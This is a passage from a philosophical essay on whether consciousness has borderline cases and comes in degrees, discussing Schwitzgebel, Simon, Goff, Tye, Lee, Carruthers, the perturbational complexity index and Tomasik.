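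The split-brain case persuades people because the patient's silent hemisphere can use what it sees in several ways, remember it for a while and communicate it. These abilities amount to an awareness of its own, so someone who thinks experience requires awareness can accept a second subject in that patient. The rat's spinal cord and the circuit that controls blood pressure have no comparable abilities, since each only adjusts a bodily response. If the blood-pressure circuit felt something, it would still do exactly what it does now, and it is hard to think of an observation that would reveal the difference.

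## Whether a gradual series leaves room for a sharp line

If a person feels something and the circuit that steadies his blood pressure doesn't, something separates systems that feel from systems that don't. The fourth step of the argument from selection is supposed to rule out any such separation. Selection runs from bacteria to people without a gap, so a defender concludes that no line can be drawn and that everything in the series feels at least slightly.

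The same reasoning fails for baldness, because a series can change gradually and still have clear cases at both ends. Suppose 100,001 men stand in a row. The first has no hair, and each man after him has one more hair than the man before, so the last has 100,000. Nobody can point to the hair that separates the bald men from the rest, but the first man is bald and the last man isn't.

Here is the argument about feeling in the same form:

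1. A person feels something.
2. If a system feels something, so does a system that is only very slightly simpler.
3. So the simplest system in the series feels something.

The second premise seems plausible for a single step, but the argument has to use it thousands of times. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because it also seems to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap. The argument works equally well in reverse. If a stone feels nothing, and a system only very slightly more complex than an unfeeling one also feels nothing, then people feel nothing. The two conclusions can't both be true, so a smooth series gives no more support to the view that everything feels than to the view that nothing does.

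Philosophers disagree about the men in the middle of the row. Many think they are borderline cases, neither determinately bald nor determinately not bald. Others think that one particular hair makes the difference, but that nobody could ever find out which. Schwitzgebel (2023) takes the first view in *Borderline consciousness* and argues that consciousness is like baldness in this respect. He contrasts both with an electron, which is either in its lowest energy state or not, leaving aside some complications of quantum theory.

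Schwitzgebel defines a borderline case of experience as a state in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that you are experiencing anything. A hazy experience doesn't meet this definition. If you picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, you are still definitely having an experience.

### Four options

Schwitzgebel starts from a list that covers every possibility:

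1. Nothing is conscious.
2. Everything is conscious.
3. Some things are conscious and others aren't, with a sharp line between them.
4. Some things are conscious and others aren't, with borderline cases in between.

An earlier version of the list, in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), had "only human beings are conscious" where this one has "nothing is conscious". Schwitzgebel now treats the human-only view as one of many ways to draw a sharp line, perhaps somewhere between *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*.

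A panpsychist who thinks that every electron is conscious still faces the question of a line, because they have to say whether every pair of electrons is also a conscious system, even when one is in your thumb and the other is on the moon. Ten particles can form 1,023 different collections, and each particle belongs to 512 of them. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles, so if every collection is conscious, the number of conscious systems that each particle in your body belongs to has roughly 10⁷⁹ digits.

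Roelofs may be willing to accept this, but most panpsychists want to say that some collections are conscious subjects and others are only collections, so they have to decide whether the boundary between the two is sharp. Even Roelofs acknowledges that it is vague which subjects count as intelligent.

People who think nothing is conscious face a similar question. Even if Frankish is right that nobody has the private qualities philosophers have argued about, an awake person still differs psychologically from a stone, and any useful word for that difference will apply to some things and not to others. Schwitzgebel asks these readers to take his argument as being about that difference. So unless we say that every scattered collection of particles is conscious, or that nothing is conscious even in a modest sense, we have to choose between a sharp line and borderline cases.

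### A sudden start

Schwitzgebel expects borderline cases mainly because scientific theories base consciousness on things that vary gradually. On the global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when enough processes in the brain can use it, but the theory sets no exact number. Jellyfish and snails also use nerve signals to coordinate movements of the whole body, which may or may not amount to a small workspace. Theories that require flexible learning need a threshold for how flexible it must be and how long the memory must last. Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own states, an ability that also seems to have developed gradually. In each case, choosing an exact point at which experience begins would be arbitrary.

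A gradual cause can have a sudden effect, though. Water cools steadily and then freezes, and a wooden beam bends a little more with each added weight until it snaps. Perhaps a growing workspace produces no experience until one last connection between neurons completes it.

Schwitzgebel replies that many things change together when water freezes. You can cut the ice into blocks, for example, or rest a coin on it. If experience started in this way, we would expect memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity to change together at that point. Waking up does change many things quickly, but experience doesn't begin there, because people dream, and they report dreams from the deeper stages of sleep as well as from rapid-eye-movement sleep. Some people apparently have experiences under general anaesthesia, and the networks in an anaesthetised brain don't all change at the same moment. Nobody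 has found a jump in abilities between one group of animals and the next, or a moment in a fetus's development when everything about its brain and behaviour changes.

A defender of the sharp line could say instead that experience switches on while almost nothing else changes, so there could be a sharp line that no experiment would reveal. But then a large change in experience would make hardly any difference to what a creature does or thinks. It would also undermine the theory that the line was supposed to fit, since experience could change completely while the workspace stayed almost the same.

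This is a good argument against anyone who says there are never borderline cases, because a single gradual transition would refute them. It is compatible with the sudden "ignition" that workspace theorists describe, since most transitions could be sudden even if some are not. Even freezing isn't instantaneous if we look closely enough. The evidence from sleep and anaesthesia shows that different features of the brain change at different times, but it doesn't reveal any borderline states. A person might still go from no experience to some experience at one exact moment, though Schwitzgebel argues that nothing we have measured gives us a reason to think this happens.

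### A pennyworth of experience

Perhaps experience begins so faintly that we shouldn't expect anything else to change when it does. Schwitzgebel compares this to money. A millionaire has far more than someone with one penny, but having a penny is still definitely different from having no money, even though a penny buys almost nothing. He borrows another example from the philosopher Charles Siewert, who imagines his visual field shrinking to a tiny grey dot, which then disappears. He has some visual experience until the dot disappears, and then none.

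It is hard to say which animal would experience only the dot. Lizards see quite well, so if a lizard has any visual experience, we would expect more than one grey dot. It would also be odd for a lizard to have experience but no visual experience. The same goes for ants and snails, whose senses are simpler but still pick up a good deal. If we keep looking for something with senses simple enough to match the dot, we go past all the animals and end up near Chalmers's thermostat. Schwitzgebel concludes that anyone who believes in a smallest possible amount of experience must either come close to panpsychism or accept that some fairly complex animal senses a great deal but experiences almost nothing.

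The second possibility is less strange than he suggests. People with blindsight can tell lines apart and walk around obstacles while reporting no visual experience, so rich sensing may not require rich experience. Perhaps nearly all vision in some species works like this. The comparison isn't decisive, because blindsight results from brain damage and some patients may have faint experiences. But it weakens the assumption that experience always matches what the senses can do.

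Schwitzgebel has another argument that doesn't depend on this assumption. When an adult falls asleep, the brain goes through complicated intermediate states, and nothing suggests that these would produce exactly one dot of experience and then none. If there is a simplest possible experience, we would expect to find it in a very simple system, not in a half-asleep human brain.

### Trying to imagine half a feeling

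The strongest reason to deny that consciousness has borderline cases is that they seem impossible to imagine. You can imagine that a snail feels something, such as a dim sensation of damp, or that it feels nothing, but it is hard to imagine a state in between. If the snail has even the faintest sensation, it definitely has an experience, just as a dim light is definitely on. The confused minute after waking isn't a borderline case either, because being confused already feels like something.

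The philosopher Jonathan Simon turns this intuition into an argument in *Vagueness and Zombies*. He begins with ordinary words such as "tall", for which Al, at five feet ten, is a borderline case. Anyone who has mastered the word, and knows that the comparison is with European men, can see from Al's height why he is a borderline case. Simon holds that every borderline case has a description of this kind, which shows why it is borderline instead of merely stating that it is.

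He then looks for such a description of a borderline case of experience. A biologist might give you a complete physical account of a slug. If zombies are conceivable, you could understand all of it and still suppose that the slug definitely feels nothing. So you can't tell from the account that the slug is a borderline case. The same is true of a physical account of a brain falling asleep, or of a message that reaches almost enough of the brain to count as broadcast.

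Descriptions in terms of experience don't help either. "A borderline case of being conscious" only restates what we wanted to understand. "It is unclear whether he is in pain, and if he isn't, he feels nothing" leaves us needing to understand how it could be unclear whether he is in pain. The philosopher Michael Tye once suggested the example of someone who hears quieter and quieter sounds through headphones until he can't tell whether he is hearing anything. But his experience of the sounds might stop at an exact point that he fails to notice.

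Simon concludes that there are no borderline cases of experience. *What* someone feels can still be vague, for example whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, and experience can be more or less intense.

Simon's argument needs only the claim that zombies are conceivable. Denying that zombies are possible lets materialists who accept this claim avoid Chalmers's conclusion, but not Simon's. He makes an exception for Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only what matter does and that consciousness depends on matter's hidden inner nature. If people one day had concepts for that inner nature, they might use them to describe a borderline case of consciousness.

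### Whether the demand makes sense

Schwitzgebel agrees that we can't imagine a borderline experience from the inside, but he thinks it is a mistake to ask for this. We can imagine what a state is like only if there is something it is like to be in it, and in a borderline case that isn't determinately true. Anyone who succeeded in imagining the state would have imagined a clear case of experience. Asking to imagine a borderline experience is like refusing to believe in colours on the edge of green until someone produces one that is definitely green. Schwitzgebel and Nelson make a similar point about partly unified minds.

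Drawing on Nagel, the reviewer of Tye's 2021 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests another reason we fail to imagine a clear case of borderline experience. Nagel thought that we imagine an experience sympathetically by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. If the experience is borderline, that state will be borderline too, and won't give us a clear example to think about.

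These replies explain why we would fail to imagine borderline cases whether or not they exist, so that failure is poor evidence against them. Simon's argument is harder to answer, because it concerns what descriptions can show. Schwitzgebel replies that our concept of consciousness may be incomplete, though he doesn't dispute that zombies are conceivable. In 1500, people could use the words "gold" and "alive" successfully without knowing what gold was made of or that anything like a virus existed. They might have thought, wrongly in both cases, that there were many grades between lead and gold and that every object was either alive or not.

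This seems to answer the argument only if "conscious" works more like "gold" than like "tall". People decide what counts as tall, so we can reasonably expect a competent speaker to recognise a borderline case from a good description, but they had to discover what gold was. Simon can allow for discoveries of this kind. He accepts, for instance, that a mixture of water and a lookalike liquid may be a borderline case of water even if some competent speakers don't realise it. But he thinks the rules for using "water" connect the word with whatever the liquid turns out to be, while nothing connects "conscious" with a physical description in the same way. Anyone who thinks experience is identical to some brain activity has reason to doubt this, since "conscious" would then refer to that activity whether or not speakers could tell. Simon's argument therefore shows that we can't recognise borderline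 cases with our present concept, but it is less convincing as a proof that there aren't any.

Another objection is that if consciousness has borderline cases, some clear cases should be closer to the borderline than others. A man with a few hundred hairs is bald, but he is closer to the borderline than a man with none. It is hard to think of two experiences where one is closer to not being an experience. Schwitzgebel answers that some words with vague boundaries don't work like "bald". Cars, lorries and bicycles are all equally vehicles, although a piece of cardboard used as a sledge is a borderline case. Familiar experiences might likewise all be equally clear cases. Alternatively, less vivid experiences, or ones that less of the brain can use, might be closer to the borderline, though he doesn't want his argument to depend on this.

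Schwitzgebel also suggests where borderline cases might be found. If flexible learning is what matters, land snails and slugs might be borderline, since bees have it and simpler relatives of the snail apparently don't. If detailed self-representation matters, the borderline cases could include animals as sophisticated as social mammals and birds. A human fetus may go through a borderline stage, and so may people who are falling asleep or waking from an anaesthetic. Most people consciously see a masked image shown for 200 milliseconds, but usually not one shown for 30. At durations in between, there may be no fact about whether they experienced it. He isn't committed to any one of these examples, and thinks only that there are probably borderline cases somewhere.

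The philosopher David Papineau also thinks that it can be indeterminate whether something is conscious, but for a different reason. He compares "consciousness" with a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. When traders introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same, there may have been no answer to whether the old word applied to it, because nobody had settled whether the word meant the substance or anything with the same use. "Consciousness" might refer either to a kind of brain activity or to the job that activity does. A silicon copy of a person would then be an unclear case even if nothing about it was halfway between two extremes. This matters more for the thermostat than for the slug. Schwitzgebel is less sure that such indeterminacy exists, because he thinks the word refers to one obvious feature that all experiences share.

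### What a sharp line would cost

The philosopher Michael Antony argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if our concept of a conscious state is correct and sharp, meaning that it allows no borderline cases, then the common versions of several theories of consciousness are false. Suppose someone says that being conscious *is* having a workspace that reaches enough of the brain. Some workspaces are borderline cases of reaching enough of it. If nothing is a borderline case of being conscious, the two can't be the same property, and the workspace theory is at best approximately right.

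This is a serious problem for physicalism, but it also affects dualists who think that laws of nature connect experience with complex brain states. In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Antony argues that our concept of consciousness is sharp, because it doesn't meet the conditions for conceiving of a borderline case. We can conceive of borderline baldness by picturing the number of hairs changing bit by bit, but he finds nothing in the concept of consciousness that could vary in this way. He also allows that the concept might change as people learn more, as the concept of life did, so his position is closer to Schwitzgebel's than it first appears.

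Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that dualists should conclude that nearly everything is conscious if they think that experience is a non-physical property of physical things and that we know its nature just by having the concept of it. He combines their view with a common theory that vagueness belongs to language, not to the world. John has an exact height, and if he is a borderline case of "tall", this is because nobody has decided whether the word starts to apply at six feet, six feet one, or somewhere else. But "having an inner life" doesn't seem to have a range of more precise meanings to choose from. If these dualists know the nature of experience, they would know of any such meanings. So they have to say that it is never vague whether something is conscious.

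Goff imagines God turning Lot's wife into a pillar of salt, as in Genesis, but one particle at a time. She was conscious at the start, and most people would say the pillar wasn't. If there can't be borderline cases, her consciousness must have disappeared when God made one tiny adjustment to one particle. A basic law of nature would then have to specify the exact arrangement of billions upon billions of particles at which experience stops.

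Goff shows how odd this would be by imagining a blue balloon that turns pink whenever it is made of three kinds of elastic in exact proportions and inflated to an exact diameter. Nobody would accept this as a basic law, and scientists would look for a simpler underlying explanation. He thinks it is more reasonable to suppose that consciousness never disappeared and that the pillar of salt is conscious too. The same reasoning applies to any large object, including a table.

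Goff's argument avoids the flaw in the argument from a smooth series. The row of men doesn't show that everyone is bald, because it has borderline cases in the middle. If experience can't have borderline cases, it either stops at an exact point or never stops, and Goff gives a reason to reject an exact point. But his argument works only for people who accept his dualist starting point, and even they could find an arbitrary law easier to believe than conscious salt. Perkins also argues, in a doctoral dissertation, that strong forms of dualism rule out borderline consciousness. Someone convinced by Schwitzgebel's case for it could treat this as a reason to reject those forms of dualism.

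The repaired argument also doesn't depend on selection. The pillar of salt doesn't have to choose or need anything, so Goff's argument doesn't support the claim that bacteria feel *because* they make decisions. His argument also doesn't extend to single particles. A law that required at least four particles for experience wouldn't be arbitrary in the same way as one that required some exact arrangement of seven billion. So Goff's argument would allow tables to be conscious even if electrons were not, whereas many panpsychists think that electrons are conscious and tables are not.

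### Tye's compromise

Schwitzgebel notes in a blog post, *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), that Tye had earlier defended the view that consciousness can be vague, though not in detail. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Tye presents the problem as a paradox. If consciousness depends on brain states or their functions, it must have borderline cases, yet he thinks we can't conceive of any.

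Tye's solution is to separate two properties. The first, which he calls consciousness*, is a bare form of experience that has no content and belongs to all the basic particles of matter. The second is ordinary consciousness, such as seeing red, which also requires a system with a representation that is ready to guide its actions and reasoning. When particles form such a system, their consciousness* passes to the whole. Tye compares this with a play whose acts are all elegant. The whole play can be elegant too, but only if the acts fit together in the right way.

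On Tye's view, a maple sapling is made of particles that are conscious*, but the tree feels nothing because it has no representations of the right kind. Tye can therefore agree with panpsychists about matter and with most other people about trees. As Schwitzgebel describes the view, consciousness* has no borderline cases, but it can still be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious.

This probably doesn't solve the paradox. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a system has a representation that is ready to guide action. Suppose a snail is a borderline case. If the snail as a whole either definitely receives consciousness* or definitely doesn't, there must be an exact point at which the transfer happens. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this point would be just as arbitrary as the ones for which Tye criticises other theories. If the transfer itself can be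 borderline, then it is indeterminate whether the snail feels anything, which Tye said we couldn't conceive of. He could answer that only the bare ingredient has to be sharp, but giving quarks a sharp property doesn't make it any easier to imagine a snail with half a feeling, which was the original difficulty.

Schwitzgebel prefers to do without the extra property because he thinks the conceivability test was mistaken from the start. The reviewer makes a similar argument by comparing consciousness with life. In the nineteenth century, many people would have said that nothing could be half alive, because an object either had a vital force or didn't. Biologists gave up the vital force and now regard viruses as borderline cases. The feeling that experience must be all or nothing might likewise come from an old picture of the mind as something added to the body. Tye rejects the comparison because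 the vital force turned out not to exist, and it would be absurd to say the same of experience. But biologists gave up a theory of life without concluding that nothing was alive, and we could give up a theory of experience without concluding that nothing is experienced.

### No line, or a blurred one

The psychologist Max Velmans divides accounts of how consciousness evolved into two groups. In discontinuity theories, consciousness first appeared at some stage, for example with the first cells, nervous systems or brains. In continuity theories, it was there in some form from the beginning and became more complex as matter did. Velmans favours continuity, partly because it removes the need to explain why consciousness began at one stage rather than another.

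The division is useful, but it makes a gradual beginning easy to overlook. If Schwitzgebel is right, there was a time when nothing on Earth was conscious and a later time when some animals were, with a stretch in between when the question had no definite answer. On this view, consciousness began, as discontinuity theories say, but not at any particular moment. Godfrey-Smith holds a view of this kind. He thinks experience built up slowly in a few branches of the animal kingdom. The evidence that nervous systems and behaviour evolved gradually fits a gradual beginning as well as it fits the view that experience was always there.

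"There is no line between feeling and unfeeling systems" can therefore mean that the boundary is blurred, or that there is no boundary because everything feels. These can't both be true. If everything feels, then the slug, the bacterium and the thermostat all definitely feel something, and there are no borderline cases. So if a defender of the argument from selection cites drowsy people, fetuses and snails as evidence that consciousness fades gradually, they are giving evidence for a blurred boundary, and therefore against the conclusion that feeling has no lower limit.

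Reber and colleagues face the same choice at the origin of life. The chemistry that produced the first cells presumably went through stages at which it was unclear whether anything was alive. If feeling arrived with life, it may also have been unclear at those stages whether anything felt. Borderline feeling would then be possible, and it could just as well have occurred much later, in early animals. Otherwise, feeling began at one exact step in a gradual chemical process, which would need at least as much explanation as the later starting points they criticise in rival theories.

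## Whether one thing can be more conscious than another

Even if the boundary between feeling and unfeeling systems is blurred, as Schwitzgebel thinks, that doesn't settle whether a person is more conscious than a mouse, since both are probably well past it. The conclusion of the argument from selection is that systems differ in consciousness only by degree, which requires the person to be more conscious.

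The philosopher Andrew Lee separates these two issues. A property can come in degrees, so that one thing has more of it than another, with or without having borderline cases. That allows four combinations:

- Mass comes in degrees but has no borderline cases. An electron has far less mass than a brick, but it definitely has some.
- Being a quark, one of the particles that make up protons, does neither. No quark is more of a quark than another, and nothing is nearly a quark.
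- Being a tree has borderline cases but doesn't come in degrees. A hazel with many stems may be somewhere between a tree and a shrub, but a full-grown oak isn't more of a tree than a full-grown birch.
- Warmth does both. One bath can be warmer than another, and a lukewarm bath is a borderline case of a warm one.

If experience is like mass, it is always either present or absent, but some creatures have more of it than others. Simon's position is compatible with this, since he denies that experience has borderline cases but allows that it can be more or less intense.

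The tree example is a bigger problem for the argument from selection. If being conscious is like being a tree, with borderline cases but no differences of amount among the clear ones, it could have been unclear for a long period whether early animals felt anything, and people today could still be no more conscious than mice. So a smooth evolutionary series doesn't by itself show that consciousness comes in amounts.

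### Half awake on a hospital trolley

Carruthers argues in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that it makes no sense to talk of degrees of felt experience. He accepts that wakefulness and perception vary. A patient may be only partly awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, and someone walking at dusk may barely make out a shape. But there is definitely something it is like to be half awake or to see a vague shape.

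Lee's distinction provides an answer. These examples suggest that the drowsy patient isn't a borderline case of consciousness, but they don't show that he has as much experience as he would if he were wide awake. Something can definitely have a property but have very little of it, as an electron does with mass.

Carruthers also appeals to the evidence for "ignition", which he takes to be all-or-nothing in humans. This is a reason to expect experience to start suddenly, but it doesn't settle how much experience follows, because activity that starts suddenly could still reach more of the brain on one occasion than on another.

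Carruthers thinks that animal minds partly resemble ours. Because he also holds that experience has no degrees, he concludes that there is no fact about whether animals have experiences. Replying to a reader, he said the same of human infants, young children and some adults with brain damage. Many parents would sooner give up the claim about degrees than accept that there is no fact about whether a crying toddler feels anything. Without that claim, one could say that the toddler has somewhat less of what adults have. Carruthers thinks nothing important is at stake, since he denies that there is any extra feeling to find.

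### An octopus, a person and a bacterium

Doctors often speak of levels of consciousness, with coma at the bottom and full alertness at the top. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016) that patients' states differ in several ways at once, so a single scale misdescribes them. One patient might perceive a lot but be unable to control their attention, while another follows simple instructions but perceives very little.

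In Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), Hohwy says that people are always either conscious or not, but vary in how much they are conscious of and what they do with it. It may therefore be more useful to ask whether someone with a severe brain injury can hear her family's voices at the bedside, or only meaningless noise, than to ask how conscious she is.

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, apply a similar idea to other species. They distinguish five dimensions: perceptual richness, evaluative richness, integration at a time, integration across time, and self-consciousness. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* explains that perceptual richness is the amount of detail an animal consciously perceives, which can differ between senses. Evaluative richness concerns how good or bad things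 feel. Integration at a time is the unity of an animal's experiences at one moment, which may be lower in a person whose brain hemispheres have been separated. Integration across time is the extent to which experience forms a continuous stream. Birch, Schnell and Clayton would give each species a profile across these dimensions, and they deny that species can be ranked on a single scale.

Invented scores for two of the dimensions show why ranking is difficult. For this example, we assume that a bacterium feels something.

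| | Perceptual richness (invented) | Integration across time (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 1 | 1 |
| Octopus | 8 | 3 |
| Human | 6 | 9 |

The bacterium scores 1 on each dimension, and the human and the octopus both score higher on each, so both rank above it whatever the weights are. But the octopus has the higher score for perception and the human has the higher score for integration, so neither ranks above the other unless we decide how much each dimension counts. Suppose perception has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and integration has a weight of 1 − *w*. The octopus then scores 3 + 5*w* in total and the human scores 9 − 3*w*, so the octopus ranks higher only if *w* is more than three quarters.

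Adding dimensions makes it harder to rank species without weighting the dimensions. *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes a later framework by Dung and Newen with ten dimensions, some of them about how an animal processes information. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated and never tied, one of two species would score higher than the other on every dimension half the time with two dimensions, one time in 16 with five, and one time in 512 with ten. Real scores would probably be related, since a larger brain might raise several of them, so more pairs could be ranked than these figures suggest.

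Even the bacterium's place at the bottom depends on which dimensions we include. If it only ever has one faint sensation, its experience has no separate parts that could fail to be integrated. We might reasonably give it the highest score for integration at any one moment, in which case the human would not score higher on every dimension.

Lee doesn't think this kind of objection rules out degrees of consciousness. Health also has many dimensions, and it may be impossible to say whether a fast runner with asthma is healthier than a man with perfect lungs and bad knees. But both are healthier than someone in intensive care. Consciousness could likewise come in degrees even if many pairs of creatures can't be ranked. A defender of the argument from selection could still say that people are more conscious than bacteria, provided that people rank higher on every dimension that counts. It would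 be harder to defend a single ranking from microbes up through plants and insects to people.

### More of whatever consciousness is

Some differences between experiences may have nothing to do with amount. Seeing red differs from seeing green, but neither is more of an experience. We need some way to tell which differences make one thing more conscious than another. *Degrees of Consciousness* (Lee, 2023) proposes that to be more conscious is to have more of whatever consciousness is.

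The temperature of a gas is a matter of how energetically its molecules move, so a hotter gas is one whose molecules have more of this energy on average. Heating gas in a sealed tin also raises its pressure, but the higher pressure isn't what makes it hotter. Similarly, even if larger brains usually went with more consciousness, having a larger brain wouldn't *be* having more consciousness unless consciousness were a matter of brain size.

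The analysis doesn't include a theory of consciousness, so the result depends on which theory is true. Lee concludes that most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees. The clearest case is integrated information theory, under which each conscious system has a quantity, Φ, and a system with a higher Φ is more conscious. The argument from selection needs a different ordering. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, although it would do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this consequence. On his theory, a system that makes only trivial selections could be more conscious than a person.

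Whether global workspace theory allows degrees of consciousness depends on the version of the theory. If being conscious means being available to many processes in the brain, then information available to more processes is more conscious. If it means having crossed the threshold for entering the workspace, then all information in the workspace is equally conscious, although one person's workspace may hold more of it than another's.

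The simplest higher-order theory leaves less room for degrees of consciousness, because a woman's thought that she is seeing a vertical line either occurs or doesn't. A defender could add that such thoughts vary in detail or strength, but would then need to explain why a more detailed thought about seeing should make the seeing more conscious, instead of just giving her more information about it.

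Biopsychism, the view that feeling comes with being alive, also doesn't by itself imply that feeling comes in degrees, because an oak isn't more alive than a bacterium. Biopsychists who think people are more conscious than bacteria have to say what people have more of. Dualists who treat experience as a basic property can say that it comes in degrees, like mass, or that it doesn't, like being a quark. Their theory doesn't settle which unless they add a law about it.

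### The grammar of "conscious"

Some philosophers think that calling one thing "more conscious than" another misunderstands the word. When "conscious" means having felt experience, they say, the phrase makes no more sense than "more pregnant than". But scientists who are fluent in English use it. Lee and Mankowitz (2026) observe in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* that on either view some competent speakers are confused about what a common word means, which both sides need to explain.

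They answer that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimal-standard gradable adjective. Gradable adjectives allow comparisons, but their standards differ. "Tall" depends on a standard that changes with the context, so one jockey can be taller than another without being tall. "Bent" and "wet" require only a minimal amount of the property. A rod with any bend in it is bent, so a rod that is more bent than another must be bent. If "conscious" is like "bent", a creature with the faintest experience is simply conscious, but another creature may be more conscious.

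This helps to explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. People who insist that a creature is either conscious or not are right that any amount of consciousness is enough to make it conscious, but people who compare a person with a snail are talking about how much each has.

Lee and Mankowitz discuss a possible objection to this account based on Nagel's phrase, and don't think it succeeds. The objection is that nobody says there is "more something it is like" to be a dog than to be a bee. But a property can have degrees even if one way of describing it sounds wrong in comparisons. It sounds just as odd to say that there is "more something" that a suitcase weighs than a handbag, but the suitcase is still heavier.

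The grammar doesn't establish that experience comes in amounts, though. English speakers can understand the claim that one house is more haunted than another whether or not ghosts exist. If Lee and Mankowitz are right, the question makes sense, but answering it takes more than knowing what the words mean.

### A number from a magnetic pulse

Neuroscientists have a number that seems to measure consciousness, called the perturbational complexity index, which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and their colleagues introduced in 2013. They hold a magnetic coil against a person's head and send a pulse through the skull, which makes some of the nerve cells underneath fire. Electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads over roughly the next third of a second. They repeat this many times and average the results.

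They then turn the recording into a large table. Each row is a place on the surface of the brain and each column is a moment in time. An entry is 1 if the pulse had a clear effect at that place and moment, and 0 if it didn't. Finally, they compress the table with a method similar to the one that makes computer files smaller. The index is

PCI = *c* · log₂ *L* / (*L* · *H*)

Here *L* is the number of entries in the table, and *c* is the number of different patterns the compression method needs to describe it. *H*, which corrects for the proportion of ones, is 1 when half the entries are ones and lower otherwise.

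In a small table of 1,024 entries, half of them ones, log₂ *L* is 10 and *H* is 1. The index is about 0.50 if it takes 51 patterns to describe the table, and about 0.20 if it takes 20.

In deep sleep, the pulse typically produces a large wave that stays near the coil or spreads uniformly, so the table is easy to compress. In someone who is awake, different regions respond at different times and affect one another, so the table compresses poorly. The index is therefore high when the response is both widespread and varied.

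In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues calibrated the index on 150 people who could communicate, some of whom had brain injuries. The recordings covered wakefulness, dreaming, deep sleep and several anaesthetics, including ketamine, which can leave people unresponsive but dreaming vividly. A cut-off of 0.31 separated every case in which people reported an experience, at the time or afterwards, from every case in which they reported none. The researchers then tested patients who couldn't report anything. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cut-off. So did 9 of the 43 whom doctors had classed as vegetative.

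This is an impressive way to detect consciousness in people who can't speak, but a measure can be graded even if what it detects isn't. For example, a laboratory pregnancy test measures the concentration of a hormone, and doctors use a cut-off to decide whether a woman is pregnant, but pregnancy itself doesn't come in degrees.

Researchers also set the index's cut-off using people's reports of *whether* they had experienced something, not how much. In the 2013 study, healthy, awake people scored between about 0.44 and 0.67, but nobody has shown that those near the top felt more than those near the bottom. If integrated information theory is correct, a higher score may roughly indicate a higher Φ and therefore more consciousness. But that inference depends on the theory, so the index can't be independent evidence that consciousness comes in degrees.

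The measure doesn't help with trees or bacteria either. A botanist could stimulate a sapling, record its electrical response and compress the result, but a value of 0.31 would mean nothing because there are no reports of experience from saplings to calibrate it against.

### An orchestra, a toothache and a worm

Listening to an orchestra might involve more experience than listening to a solo flute, because it includes hearing the drums, the oboes and everything else. Or you might have an experience in both cases, with the orchestra only making its contents more complex, just as a long sentence contains more information than a short one without being more of a sentence. Lee treats all your experiences together as what it is like to be you at that moment. Complexity changes what that is like, but this leaves open whether it also makes you more conscious.

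One reader of Carruthers suggested measuring experience by the number of bits of information he was aware of. On that measure, the orchestra would score much higher. But random dots on an untuned television contain more information than a picture of a face, because they are unpredictable, and few people would say they are more conscious when they look at the dots. Counting only the information a viewer takes in would exclude most of the dots, but that measure would depend on how well he can pick out and remember what he sees, which is close to measuring access.

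The argument from selection depends on more complex selection involving more feeling, and ordinary life gives some reason to doubt that it does. A chess player who calmly compares twenty continuations makes a far more complex selection than someone who pulls his hand off a hot stove, but the person with the burn surely feels more. People also often seem to feel less of what they do as they get better at it. A learner driver notices every gear change, while an experienced driver handles heavier traffic and later remembers hardly any of it. She may have experienced it and forgotten, but if not, her selections became more skilful as she felt less of them.

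Tomasik expects complex thought and rich inner life to go together, at least roughly. He cites a passage in which Dennett ties the capacity to suffer to the capacity for wide-ranging and finely discriminating desires and expectations. He also considers the argument that intelligence is understanding things and sentience is understanding one's own mental states, so greater intelligence directed inwards means greater sentience. He admits that this argument doesn't help, because "understanding" is as unclear as the words it is supposed to explain. He also grants that the relationship isn't perfect. Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, calmly working out the best course of action, may be more successful than a baby crying for its bottle.

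Babies are a more serious exception than Tomasik allows. Their desires are neither wide-ranging nor finely discriminating, yet most people think a baby in pain suffers a great deal. It may even suffer more than an adult who understands that the pain will soon stop. An adult's expectations can add dread and regret, but those are further kinds of suffering and needn't make the original pain stronger.

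Tomasik also suggests an exercise for getting some idea of what it is like to be a worm. You sit still with your eyes closed, ignore sounds and smells, silence the voice in your head, then scratch your scalp and turn your face towards a light. He warns that this is far from adequate, since the human machinery is still there, perhaps including a sense of being a self, and the real difference would be many times greater. The exercise removes much of the content of experience, but the scratch feels no fainter with your eyes closed and may even feel sharper. So the part of the exercise we can carry out suggests an experience that is simpler but no weaker.

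The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, leans towards the view that nearly everything feels something, while complex and flexible systems are also aware of their feelings. If he is right, complexity adds awareness of feelings, but it might not add any feeling beyond whatever it is like to be aware in this way.

### How steeply concern can fall

Tomasik attributes some consciousness to everything, but he doesn't think this commits him to caring about everything equally. Every living thing reacts against damage to some extent, and he sees no break in the physics at which our concern should drop to zero, though he says it can fall "very steep[ly]" without one. He cares more about insects than about plants, fungi or bacteria, because he considers insects vastly more complex.

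Tomasik's account of pain gives a reason to think one thing can be more conscious than another. He expects agony to involve classing a stimulus as bad, recoiling from it, learning to avoid it, concentrating on its source, storing bad memories of it, and trying to escape even if that means giving up other things that matter. A rat probably does all of this. The reaction of *E. coli* to a repellent resembles one or two of these responses, and a thermostat program does even less. Complexity alone is a more doubtful reason, since a thunderstorm is complex too.

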